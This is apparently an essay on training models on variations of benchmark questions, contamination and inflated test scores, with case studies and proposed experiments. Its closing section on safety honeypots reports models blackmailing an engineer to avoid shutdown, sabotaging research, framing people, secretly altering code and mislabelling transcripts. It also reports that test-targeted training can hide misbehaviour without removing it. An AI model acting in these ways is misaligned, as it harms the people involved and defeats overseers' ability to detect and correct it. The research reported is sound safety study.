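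A strong memory could prevent GRPO from doing this. Suppose a model recites the old answer with probability r and otherwise works out the right answer half the time. If r is 0, a group of eight attempts contains both right and wrong answers 99% of the time, so GRPO can nearly always learn from it. If r is 0.9, only 5% of attempts at a renumbered problem succeed, and the share of mixed groups falls to 34%. If r is 0.99, the share is 4%. If the developer only rewords the problem, reciting the old answer earns the reward, so almost every attempt succeeds when r is high, but the share of mixed groups is the same as for a renumbered problem at each value of r.

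In practice r may be low, since rewording problems was enough to stop recall in Schaeffer and colleagues' small models. Their other results suggest that fine-tuning on fresh problems first, or raising the temperature during training, could lower r further.

It also matters whether the leaked data included the working or only the answer. A model that has memorised only "22" for the baker's question has nothing to reuse when the numbers change. One that has memorised "6 × 12 = 72, and 72 − 50 = 22" could learn to put 9, 15 and 80 in the same places. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) found something similar with facts. Its models first memorised pairs of items joined by a meaningless symbol. After training on a few examples that gave the symbol a meaning, they could generalise over the pairs they had memorised. It is not known whether memorised solutions can become useful in this way.

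### An experiment that would test premise 4

No published study appears to have trained a model on variations of the same seed questions, with and without first having it memorise those questions, and compared how well the training transferred. The Olmo 3 runs can't provide this comparison because the base model's training data already contained many of the test questions or close equivalents. The Knights and Knaves experiments can't either, because they used altered puzzles only for testing.

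A suitable experiment would start with new, unpublished problems and a model that can solve some of them. The researchers would divide the problems at random into sets A and B. They would train one copy of the model on A until it had memorised the solutions, and another copy on B. Each copy would then go through two separate training runs, one on variations of A and one on variations of B. All four runs would use the same number of problems and end with a test on unrelated mathematics. Here are some invented scores:

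| Starting model | Score after variations of A | Score after variations of B |
|---|---|---|
| Has memorised A | 58 | 61 |
| Has memorised B | 60 | 59 |

Models trained on variations of memorised seeds score (58 + 59)/2 = 58.5 on average, and those trained on variations of the other seeds score (61 + 60)/2 = 60.5. Swapping the sets cancels out any difference in their quality, so the two-point gap measures how much memorisation lowers the score. If both starting models scored 55, variations of memorised seeds raised the score by 3.5 points and variations of the others raised it by 5.5, so memorised seeds would be less useful but still worth varying.

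The test would have to be large, because with 2,000 problems and scores near 60%, the gap has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which would make a two-point drop hard to detect. Comparing results problem by problem would help, as would repeating every run. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with different numbers of copies, because weak memorisation may be harmless even if strong memorisation is not. Two extra runs, one on exact copies of the seeds and one on an equal number of unrelated new problems, would show whether variations are worth making.

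Some of the tools exist. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a setting that controls how strongly a model memorises chosen examples. In its tests, accuracy rose on those examples and stayed stable on unseen ones, so researchers could vary memorisation without changing the model's general ability. Wei and colleagues have released models whose training data contains randomly chosen test questions, along with versions trained without them. But most of those questions test knowledge, common sense or language and have few solution steps to vary, so researchers would need to insert mathematics or programming problems in the same way.

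A study could take less compute by using an existing model and sorting leaked problems by whether the model can complete them from their opening words. Researchers could then train separate copies on variations of the memorised and unmemorised problems. But the problems would not be split between these groups at random. Memorised problems are likely to be older and more widely discussed, and the model's training data may include many good explanations of how to solve them.

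## What training on variations does to test scores

When training on variations makes a model better at solving problems, its score on the benchmark that supplied the seed problems can still rise by more than its ability does. This measurement objection applies even if all four premises of the argument for the practice are true.

### How two models change places

In the invented example below, the developer of model A trains it on variations of a benchmark's questions, and the developer of model B does not. Neither developer has prepared its model for the control benchmark.

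| Model | Varied benchmark (%) | Control benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, before training on variations | 50 | 48 |
| A, after training on variations | 68 | 51 |
| B | 56 | 55 |

Training raised model A's control score by three points, so it did improve the model. But A now scores 12 points higher than model B on the varied benchmark and four points lower on the control, so someone who uses the varied benchmark to choose a model for new problems will choose A, even though B is better at them.

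If a score S is the sum of ability T and inflation b, the gap between the two models is:

S(A) − S(B) = [T(A) − T(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)]

The benchmark ranks the models wrongly whenever A's extra inflation is larger than B's lead in ability. If we take the control score as the measure of ability, A has 17 points of inflation and B has one, and that 16-point difference is larger than B's four-point lead. If every model's score were inflated equally, the ranking would still be correct, but progress from one year to the next would look too fast.

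*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found a similar reversal when it compared fine-tuned versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model. One version trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three exact copies of six whole benchmarks, and another trained on 1.2 million clean examples. The contaminated version scored higher on the Minerva Math benchmark, with 44.5% against 37.5%. Across all six benchmarks, however, it averaged 53.3%, while the clean version averaged 61.2%. Even the 53.3% overstates the contaminated version's ability, because it had trained on all six tests.

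### Rewording a whole test

Rewording the questions doesn't prevent this. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two 13-billion-parameter models on reworded versions of entire tests, then tested them on the original questions. They used Llama 2 for GSM8K and MMLU, which is a broad test of academic knowledge, and CodeLlama for HumanEval.

| Test | Before (%) | After training on reworded questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
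| MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 |

On HumanEval, the fine-tuned model beat GPT-4, which scored 67.0%, although GPT-4 was surely better at programming. Training on versions less similar to the test questions raised the score by less. CodeLlama reached only 48.2% after training on HumanEval solutions translated from Python into C.

These results show that training on reworded test questions can inflate scores, but they don't measure how much the models learned. The team reworded every question, which left no unseen items to test on, and used no control benchmark. The MMLU and GSM8K rewordings also kept their original answers, so recall alone could explain those scores. Variations with new numbers would probably inflate scores less.

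### Variations already in the training data

Model B in the example had no special preparation, but few real models are like it, because variations of test questions are common in ordinary training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's data, consisting of a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the later training sets. For each test question, they took the 100 most similar texts in each dataset and used a judge model to look for semantic duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so checking only that match would have missed most of the problems that had duplicates.

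The MBPP figure depends as much on MBPP as on Olmo 3. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which programmers do often, so any large collection of Python code will contain solutions. The CodeForces figure is more troubling because contest problems are supposed to be new. However, the easier ones were more likely to have duplicates.

Developers can also produce variations of test questions by accident. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's questions in CodeAlpaca, a training set that GPT-3.5 generated.

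Standard filters remove very few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published methods to the pairs they had found. The table gives the percentage that each would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 50 characters, as used for GPT-4 | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| Shared run of 13 words or tokens, as used for GPT-3 | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
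| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

The comparison is a little harsh on string matching, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data and may have removed the most obvious copies. But finding nothing with a string-matching filter is almost no evidence that the training data is free of variations.

### The Soofi S case

In July 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that the model beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Eleven days later, The Decoder added that the consortium had found reworded GPQA questions in its training data.

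*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) explains how GPQA's test questions got into QA-base, a dataset the consortium built from paraphrased questions in English and German. The questions were supposed to come from the training sets of 25 benchmarks, which is a common and accepted practice. But GPQA has no training set. Its publishers distribute the test questions under the label "train", and the consortium's program selected data by label. The same mistake brought in three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling. Outsiders noticed the GPQA questions when they examined the published dataset.

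The consortium had therefore run an accidental trial of training on surface variations of a live test. QA-base as a whole made up only about 0.05% of the data prepared for the second phase of training. The leak was not apparent from the score curves during that phase. The GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and the science and technology part of MMLU by 9.0.

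Nobody knows how much of the GPQA gain was false, because the consortium didn't train a clean version for comparison. Soofi S led Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA, but by only 1.1 on the science and technology part of MMLU and 1.2 on ARC-Challenge, and it trailed by 0.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The GPQA lead looks suspicious beside the results on these related tests. But Soofi S also led by 15.4 points on one set of competition mathematics problems, where the audit reported no leak, so large leads can have other causes. Some of the GPQA lead could also be chance, since a score on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

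The consortium withdrew its GPQA results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison. It also released a corrected dataset and now checks each source against a list based on the benchmark's original publication, which should prevent the same error. Its other new safeguard, a search for shared runs of words, would catch few paraphrases like the ones that caused the problem. According to The Decoder, a consortium partner confirmed the model's results on questions it had withheld from training. Testing on withheld questions is the right kind of check, but a partner isn't an independent tester.

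The programming results in the revised report resemble the invented example. Soofi S scored higher than Nemotron on HumanEval (73.8% against 72.2%) and MBPP (70.2% against 67.5%), but lower on LBPP, a benchmark designed with contamination in mind (31.0% against 38.1%). The cause is unknown, and the tests are small enough that the differences could be luck. The HumanEval lead, for example, is only two or three problems.

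By then, GPQA Diamond had also become much less useful for comparing the strongest models. On its *GPQA Diamond* page, updated in September 2026, Vals AI lists a top score of 95.45% and calls the benchmark saturated. Developers of weaker models such as Soofi S, which scored less than half that, could still use it to tell models apart.

### Removing reworded questions

Nvidia took a much stricter approach to its next models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) counts paraphrases as contamination, along with what it calls "method leakage", which suggests that some variations with new numbers could count too. The team checked its post-training data, meaning the examples for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, against 30 benchmarks. The check had four steps:

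1. A program reduces each training example to its problem statement and strips out stock phrases.
2. It looks for benchmark questions that share word sequences with the example or have a similar embedding.
3. A judge model classifies each candidate pair as a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer, a leaked method or a harmless resemblance, and rates its severity.
4. The program removes the example if the judge finds severe contamination.

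This removed 20,671 examples (about 0.09% of the total) that matched 1,808 benchmark questions. To test the method, the team made over 10,000 altered versions of questions from GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and mixed them with similar but unrelated problems. The judge caught 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions and 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench tasks, and wrongly flagged one unrelated problem. If it does equally well on real data, and the search in step 2 misses nothing, between 3,000 and 5,500 contaminated examples remain. The true number could be much higher if natural variations are harder to recognise than artificial ones.

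Nvidia does this to build a better model as well as to report accurate scores. Developers use benchmarks during training to decide which version of a model to keep. If contamination inflates some versions' scores more than others, they may keep a worse version. A developer who trains on variations of a test therefore can't rely on that test to choose between versions, even if it never publishes the scores.

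In the same report, Nvidia describes building a training environment for financial research that targets the skills measured by a public benchmark, the Vals AI Finance Agent test. Its team compared their training questions with the benchmark's categories and wrote more where they found gaps. This kind of training prepares a model for the benchmark's task without using its questions, but it too can raise the score by more than it improves general ability.

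### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call such preparation "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They argue that it makes comparisons unfair when some models have had more of it than others, though they don't regard it as cheating. Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing, which they did with more than 50 models on MMLU and GSM8K. Newer models had outscored older ones pretrained with similar amounts of computing power, but most of that advantage disappeared after this fine-tuning.

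In the invented example, B might rise from 56% to 72% on the varied benchmark after the same practice, while A, which has little left to gain, rises from 68% to 69%. B would then rank above A, as it does on the control benchmark.

Fine-tuning models on the same practice questions before comparing them works best when they differ in how familiar they are with a type of question. It works less well if one of them has seen variations of the actual test items. Practice on other graduate science questions wouldn't give Nemotron the particular facts that Soofi S may have picked up from reworded GPQA questions. Fine-tuning both models on variations of the test itself would make their preparation more equal, but both scores might then approach 100%, which would make the comparison uninformative. The method also requires access to each model's weights or a fine-tuning service, and it measures what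 a model can do after extra training, whereas a user may want to know what it can do as released.

### Control benchmarks

Reporting a control benchmark is simpler. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a benchmark from the same field that the model scores well above chance on, a condition their own control for murder mysteries didn't meet.

The control needs to be large to detect small differences. In the invented example, B leads A by four points on the control. With both scores near 50%, the control would need about 1,250 questions for that gap to equal two standard errors, and HumanEval has 164. Comparing the models question by question reduces the number needed, and combining several controls reduces the number each one needs.

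A control also stops working once developers prepare for it. If model A's developers also train on variations of the control, both scores will be inflated and similar. Private questions and one-time contests are safer. Yang and colleagues argued for one-time exams in 2023.

### What outsiders can detect

When a developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders can only infer what it contains from the model's behaviour. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested whether models would recite benchmark questions. The researchers gave four base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other test questions with their answers, including 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K.

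The team then recalculated each model's scores, counting every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2%, the highest of the four, to 68.6%, the lowest. This correction is too severe, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has memorised. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the items were unrecited, so the model had solved about 86% of those. That figure may be too generous, since ERNIE could have memorised some of those questions too. Its true place in the ranking is therefore uncertain.

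Recitation is good evidence that a model trained on exact copies of a question, but it is little help in detecting training on variations. We have no reason to expect a model trained on a hundred reworded versions of a question to reproduce the original word for word.

Testing a model on new variations can show that it relies on recall. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a test using 89 programming tasks and altered versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The original scores may have been too high, though some of the drop may come from the altered tasks being harder. Kimi stayed ahead on both versions, so the original scores ranked these two models correctly.

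Fresh variations are least informative about a model that has trained on variations, because it has practised on exactly this kind of question. Like the model that Mondorf and colleagues fine-tuned, it may cope well with new names and numbers whether or not it has improved at anything else. A tester would need variations of a kind that the developer had not used, such as plan-breaking ones, or questions from another source. Dekoninck and colleagues proposed a measure that compares a score with what the model's results elsewhere predict. It suits this case better because it doesn't depend on recall.

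### Planting known questions

Developers could instead try to measure the inflation and subtract it. They would write new questions in the style of the benchmark, choose half at random, and add variations of that half to the training data. Chemists use a similar technique called spiking, in which they add a known amount of a substance to a sample and measure how much the reading changes.

Suppose the trained model solves 70% of the questions with planted variations and 58% of the others, so planting raised the score by 12 points. If a search of the training data finds natural variations of 60% of the real benchmark's questions, the estimated inflation is 0.6 × 12, or 7.2 points, and a score of 68% is corrected to 60.8%. With 200 questions in each half, the 12-point estimate has a standard error of nearly five points, so the correction is rough.

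Spiking can also fail completely. In the murder-mystery experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on rewritten versions of half the mysteries raised the score on both halves about equally, while the control score stayed flat. Spiking would have shown no inflation, because it measures only how much more a variation raises the score on its own seed than on the other test questions. To measure the rest, the developer would have to train a second model without any planted questions and test both models on a control.

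The number of copies planted also matters. The scores of Schaeffer and colleagues' small models jumped suddenly as that number grew, so a correction based on one number of copies can't safely be applied to another.

### Saying what the model trained on

A much easier option is to disclose how the benchmark was used. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a paper on a model for industrial purchasing, removed exact copies of its benchmark's questions from the training data but used the model's errors on that benchmark to decide what training data to create. It therefore describes the benchmark as a development tool, not a blind test. Readers then know not to treat the score as an independent measurement, but they can't tell how much it is inflated.

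Developers need to disclose which benchmarks are affected even when they don't report scores on them, because other people may run them. Droste and colleagues named all four affected benchmarks for this reason, although they had published results on only one. *K2-Horizon* searched its data for questions from 208 benchmarks but removed the matches only for the 18 it reported. It disclosed this, so outside testers know to be careful with the other 190.

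### Which readings survive

The measurement objection hardly weakens the weak reading, under which developers train on variations of retired tests and report no score on them. Developers should still say which benchmarks they used, because otherwise someone else may test the model on one of them and take the result at face value.

The case for the middle reading, which extends the practice to live tests, is weaker. The developer loses the test both as a published score and as a guide for choosing between versions of the model. If the variations go into a public dataset, as QA-base did, every later developer who trains on it also loses the test, without having agreed to give it up. Only unusually valuable problems and good substitutes for the test could justify that loss.

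The strong reading, that the score remains a fair measure, is false as a general rule. Yang and colleagues' results on reworded tests refute it for surface variations, at least when a model trains on little else. It may still hold in particular cases. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on duplicates of MBPP exercises, its HumanEval score rose more than its MBPP score, so the MBPP gain may not have overstated the improvement. But they could tell only because they had also tested the model on HumanEval, and the HumanEval score is then the better one for comparing models.

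## Whether covering known tasks is enough

Training on variations often produces only shallow generalisation, a gain that stays within one benchmark. This may not matter if developers can train on variations of every task people need. A small firm that wants a model to draft invoices and repair spreadsheets, for example, may not care whether it can also solve unfamiliar puzzles. But this argument assumes that developers can list the useful tasks and produce closely spaced variations of each, and that users' requests will fall between those variations.

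Spiesberger and colleagues raise this as a fundamental objection to their own study. They credit it to a 2024 post by François Chollet, a 2025 interview with Richard Sutton, and *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, a 2024 paper by Gavin Leech and colleagues (Leech also worked on their study). Chollet and Sutton, however, describe the approach in order to criticise it.

### Templates and the size of the world

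François Chollet, who designed the original ARC-AGI test, argues that language models become somewhat useful only after a "dense sampling" of everything there is to know and do, because they store methods as templates (post reproduced in *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*). A pupil who has memorised how to solve ax + b = c can use the same template to solve 3x + 5 = 2 and 2x + 3 = 6. Chollet calls this a higher form of memorisation, and contrasts it with a pupil who knows only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide, and works out the method from those. If Chollet is right, plan-preserving variations teach templates, and a model needs a new template for each kind of task.

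Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, doubts that anyone could list every task a model will need. In *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that the dream behind large language models is to teach them everything in advance, so that they never have to learn while in use. But new employees become useful by learning how their company works and what its clients like, and nobody could have put all of that into a training set. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator.

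A supporter of coverage could reply that the list can include the general task of reading a client's old emails and following the preferences in them, rather than every client's preferences. Developers can create variations of this task by inventing clients. This should work when the relevant facts fit into the text that a model receives with a request. It seems less promising for what an employee learns through months of trial and error.

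### What a test of covered tasks measures

Spiesberger and colleagues accept the objection but give two answers. The first is that developers who rely on coverage should say openly that they have given up an assumption behind ordinary testing. Under the standard theory, empirical risk minimisation, a developer picks the model with the lowest average error on a training sample. A separate test sample then shows how well the model does on new cases. If the training data contains close relatives of the test questions, the score measures performance only on covered tasks.

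Suppose a share u of users' requests falls outside the covered tasks. The overall failure rate is then:

failure rate = (1 − u) × failure rate on covered tasks + u × failure rate on other tasks

If 95% of requests are for tasks covered in training, and a model fails 2% of these and 40% of the rest, it fails 3.9% of all requests. A test containing only covered tasks would show a failure rate of 2% and miss the uncovered tasks, which account for just over half the failures.

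Their other answer is that a model could fill the gaps between its training examples perfectly and still not be as useful as one that can handle unfamiliar tasks. They cite a 2021 paper by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun whose title states that learning in high dimension always amounts to extrapolation. A simplified calculation shows why gaps are hard to avoid. If developers draw n examples at random and each has d independent features, the chance that a new request lies between the lowest and highest training values on every feature is:

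((n − 1)/(n + 1))ᵈ

Suppose a new request is drawn from the same distribution as 1,000 training examples, and its features are independent. The chance that it falls within the examples' range is 99.8% for one feature, but only about 14% for all of 1,000 features. The features of real tasks are related, so the true chance is higher, and a request slightly outside the range may still be easy. But even a large set of variations may leave many requests outside its range.

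Combinations of skills cause a similar problem. A user might ask a model to fix a bug, follow the company's style and explain the change to a customer. If developers cover 200 separate skills, there are 1,313,400 ways to choose three of them. Developers won't write many variations of every combination, so the model has to combine skills that it practised separately. Sun, Hu and colleagues found only limited gains on mathematics problems that combined two practised skills, while *RL Grokking Recipe* found that models could combine skills in programming.

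So coverage still depends on some transfer, although wider coverage may make transfer easier. Zeng and colleagues found that models trained on more kinds of generated problem did better on unfamiliar kinds. This is probably the best evidence for a modest version of the coverage argument, which is that training on a wide range of tasks will help with some that developers left out.

### How developers choose what to cover

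The list of tasks may also follow benchmarks more closely than it follows users' needs. Benchmarks usually come with an automatic check, so developers can easily turn similar tasks into training environments for RLVR, which are sets of tasks that a program can mark (Karpathy, 2025, *2025 LLM Year in Review*). According to Karpathy, teams at AI companies build environments close to the benchmarks, a practice he likens to training on the test set, and their models become much stronger on those kinds of tasks than on others.

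Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and now head of Safe Superintelligence, suspects that this happens inadvertently. In a November 2025 interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), he suggested that researchers want good test results on release day, so they take ideas for training from the tests. Patel replied that developers could widen the range of environments, for example by training models to build good applications as well as to win coding contests. Alternatively, he said, they could look for a way of training in which practice at one task improves performance on others.

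Karpathy and Sutskever know the industry well, but neither gives measurements, and Sutskever was partly repeating what others had said. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year, treats apparent progress as an unknown mixture of real gains in general capability, hidden contamination, "benchmaxxing" (optimising for benchmarks) and "usemaxxing" (optimising for particular uses). For a supporter of coverage, optimising for uses is the goal, and it is a problem only when people mistake the result for general ability.

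Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, compare the industry to a school system built around exams. They argue that a benchmark score mixes skill at exams with the ability to handle unseen tasks. To look for signs of contamination, they had copies of a model delete parts of a question, rewrite it and add irrelevant material. Another copy then answered from the combined versions. Several models did better this way than when a single copy passed on the full question, which they attribute to the fragments triggering recall of the benchmark.

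Other explanations are possible. Several incomplete versions can together supply what each one lacks, the copy meant to pass on the full question may have left something out, and the test had only 100 questions. The test also doesn't measure how well models handle new kinds of task.

### Two students

Sutskever compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the proof techniques, and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are an even more extreme case than the first student, because developers collect every contest problem and then use data augmentation to make more.

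The comparison doesn't separate practice from talent, because the student who needed only 100 hours was probably a faster learner to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that a contest score equals general ability plus 10 × log₁₀(hours of practice). If both students score 90, the one with 10,000 hours has an ability of 50 and the one with 100 hours has an ability of 70. The extra practice hides this difference in ability but doesn't cause it. When Patel asked what the more gifted student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered that such people have an "it" factor.

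The example is therefore a good reason not to infer general ability from a score that took enormous practice, but it doesn't show that practice narrows anyone's abilities. To show that, we would have to compare the same student with and without the extra hours. The experiments by Liang and colleagues come closer, since they tested one model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The training had little effect on the model's performance in other subjects, although within mathematics it encouraged an unhelpful bias towards whole-number answers.

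Patel also suggested that pretraining might be the equivalent of those 10,000 hours, since the data already contains so much practice. If so, models get broad practice before developers add any variations, which makes them less like a student who has only trained for contests.

Chollet similarly contrasts pupils who ignore the lesson but improvise their way through the test with studious ones who can't depart from what they memorised. The person who reposted Chollet's text asked why these had to be different kinds of mind, and suggested that GPT-4 might be the studious pupil and GPT-6 the improviser.

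### When the syllabus changes

Imagine a student who has drilled every variation of the quadratic equations in ten years of exam papers, and can solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 with any numbers and in any notation used in those papers. The exam board then changes the syllabus. How much the drill helps depends on the change:

| New question | Answer | What the student needs |
|---|---|---|
| A garden's length and width add up to 5 metres and its area is 6 square metres. How long are the sides? | 2 and 3 metres | The old method in a new setting |
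| For which values of x is x² − 5x + 6 less than 0? | Between 2 and 3 | The old method, plus reasoning about signs |
| What is the chance of exactly two heads in five tosses of a fair coin? | 5/16 | A different method |

The student will probably solve the garden problem, may solve the inequality, and has learned almost nothing that helps with the coin problem. The models that Sun, Hu and colleagues trained showed a similar pattern. The drill could even do harm on the inequality if the student answers "2 and 3" out of habit. Some models in *MATH-Perturb* misapplied old methods in this way. A student who understood why the method works would notice that (x − 2)(x − 3) is negative only when the two brackets have different signs.

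A supporter of coverage would add new kinds of task to the training data as they appear. How well this works depends on how often they appear and how quickly developers can produce practice material for them. Suppose that 2% of users' requests shift to new kinds of task each year, and developers need six months to cover each kind. At any time, the model won't have practised the kind of task involved in about 1% of requests. If developers need only one month, the share falls to about 0.2%. That would be acceptable for many commercial uses, especially if users can spot the failures.

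The student might also write practice questions from the new syllabus, as AlphaProof generated its own variations of olympiad problems. A system that can do this can be trained on fewer tasks in advance, but it needs a reliable way to check its work.

A poor result on the day of the change wouldn't prove that the student can't do the mathematics. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. Memorising the tutor's questions would explain this, but they caution that failing a particular task doesn't always mean lacking the ability. For example, language models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", partly because they receive text as tokens, which may each contain several letters. Similarly, a student who knows how to solve a problem might fail because the notation is unfamiliar.

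A fairer comparison would be to give the drilled student and a classmate the new textbook for a week, then test both. Researchers could similarly train one model on variations and another for the same amount on unrelated problems, then give both a few dozen examples of a new kind of task and see which improves faster. If the model trained on variations learned more slowly, that would be evidence for Sutskever's worry, which the analogy of the two students can't provide.

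### New kinds of task in 2026

During 2026, AI models solved several famous open problems in mathematics. They can't have memorised the solutions, because nobody had found them. This makes it much harder to maintain Chollet's 2024 claim that language models cannot adapt to novelty without help from something like a search process. There is now a benchmark made up of open mathematics problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses.

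However, an open problem isn't necessarily a new kind of task. Its solution may combine known techniques, and developers can give models a great deal of practice at proving theorems because programs can check formal proofs. A supporter of coverage could say that this practice on known theorems prepared the models for unknown ones. But a famous open problem differs from a solved exercise far more than one variation of a question differs from another, so the proofs are also evidence that models can go well beyond what they practised.

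The proofs don't show how much the training on variations contributed. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model with and without variations and count the open problems each version solves.

Leading models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, so whatever they had practised by then didn't cover its puzzles, and they couldn't work them out on the spot. Within eight months, the best scores had risen steeply. Newer models may be better at learning unfamiliar rules, or developers may have built similar practice environments once they knew the format. The scores fit both explanations, but the first gives more reason to expect that models will do well on the next unfamiliar test.

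### Practising for a safety test

Developers can add a missing task to their list when users complain about it. Waiting for complaints is a poor way to handle dangerous behaviour, which may be rare, take a form that nobody has thought of, and do serious harm before anyone notices. Safety researchers therefore test models on a few tempting scenarios, called honeypots, that stand in for many others. In one well-known honeypot, a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer.

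*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained a model on variations of these tests. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three honeypots involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The team had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. They also tried training on better responses, and on a very different dataset in which users face an ethical dilemma and the assistant advises them.

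| Training data | Misbehaviour on the honeypots (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that resist the temptation | 15 |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also reason about ethics | About 3 |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | About 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, without a final rewrite of the responses | 19 |

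Training on scenarios similar to the honeypots lowered the rate of misbehaviour on them but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which had not been trained on honeypot-like scenarios. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it overall.

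The advice data matched the best result on the honeypots with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million. It also produced the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment. Using training scenarios unlike the test doesn't seem to be enough, though. As the last row of the table shows, the advice data hardly helped without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for its models. The quality of the reasoning in the responses seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of scenarios.

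Some simple variations did help. Most of Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the honeypots gave the model tools. The team added tool descriptions to the chats and varied the instructions before each one. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for them, but misbehaviour on the honeypots still fell substantially. Varying the context of a task can therefore extend good behaviour to new situations even when the task itself doesn't change.

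What a model learns from a set of examples also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Models given the same fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents described. So two developers could train on the same variations of a safety test and get models that behave differently outside the test.

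Kutasov and colleagues still think direct practice makes sense for narrow problems, such as a known trick for getting round a model's safeguards, where the developer knows what to cover. Broader failures can depend on contextual details that a test leaves out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on security advice with an educational framing. In one version, the model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions were presented as material for a security training class.

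People can also extend the list by searching for new failures. After Anthropic reported progress on the original blackmail tests, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested models from several companies in many other simulated situations (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). They found models secretly altering code, helping to hide fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence later decisions, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. They warn against using their figures to rank the models, because they adjusted the scenarios to particular models while searching. The figures also don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

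Even in situations that developers have thought of, a model that passes every test may still fail in rare cases. If a model passes all of 3,000 independent scenarios, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would mean about 10,000 failures over 10 million similar uses. The calculation assumes that real uses resemble the test scenarios, so it doesn't limit the failure rate in situations that nobody thought to include.
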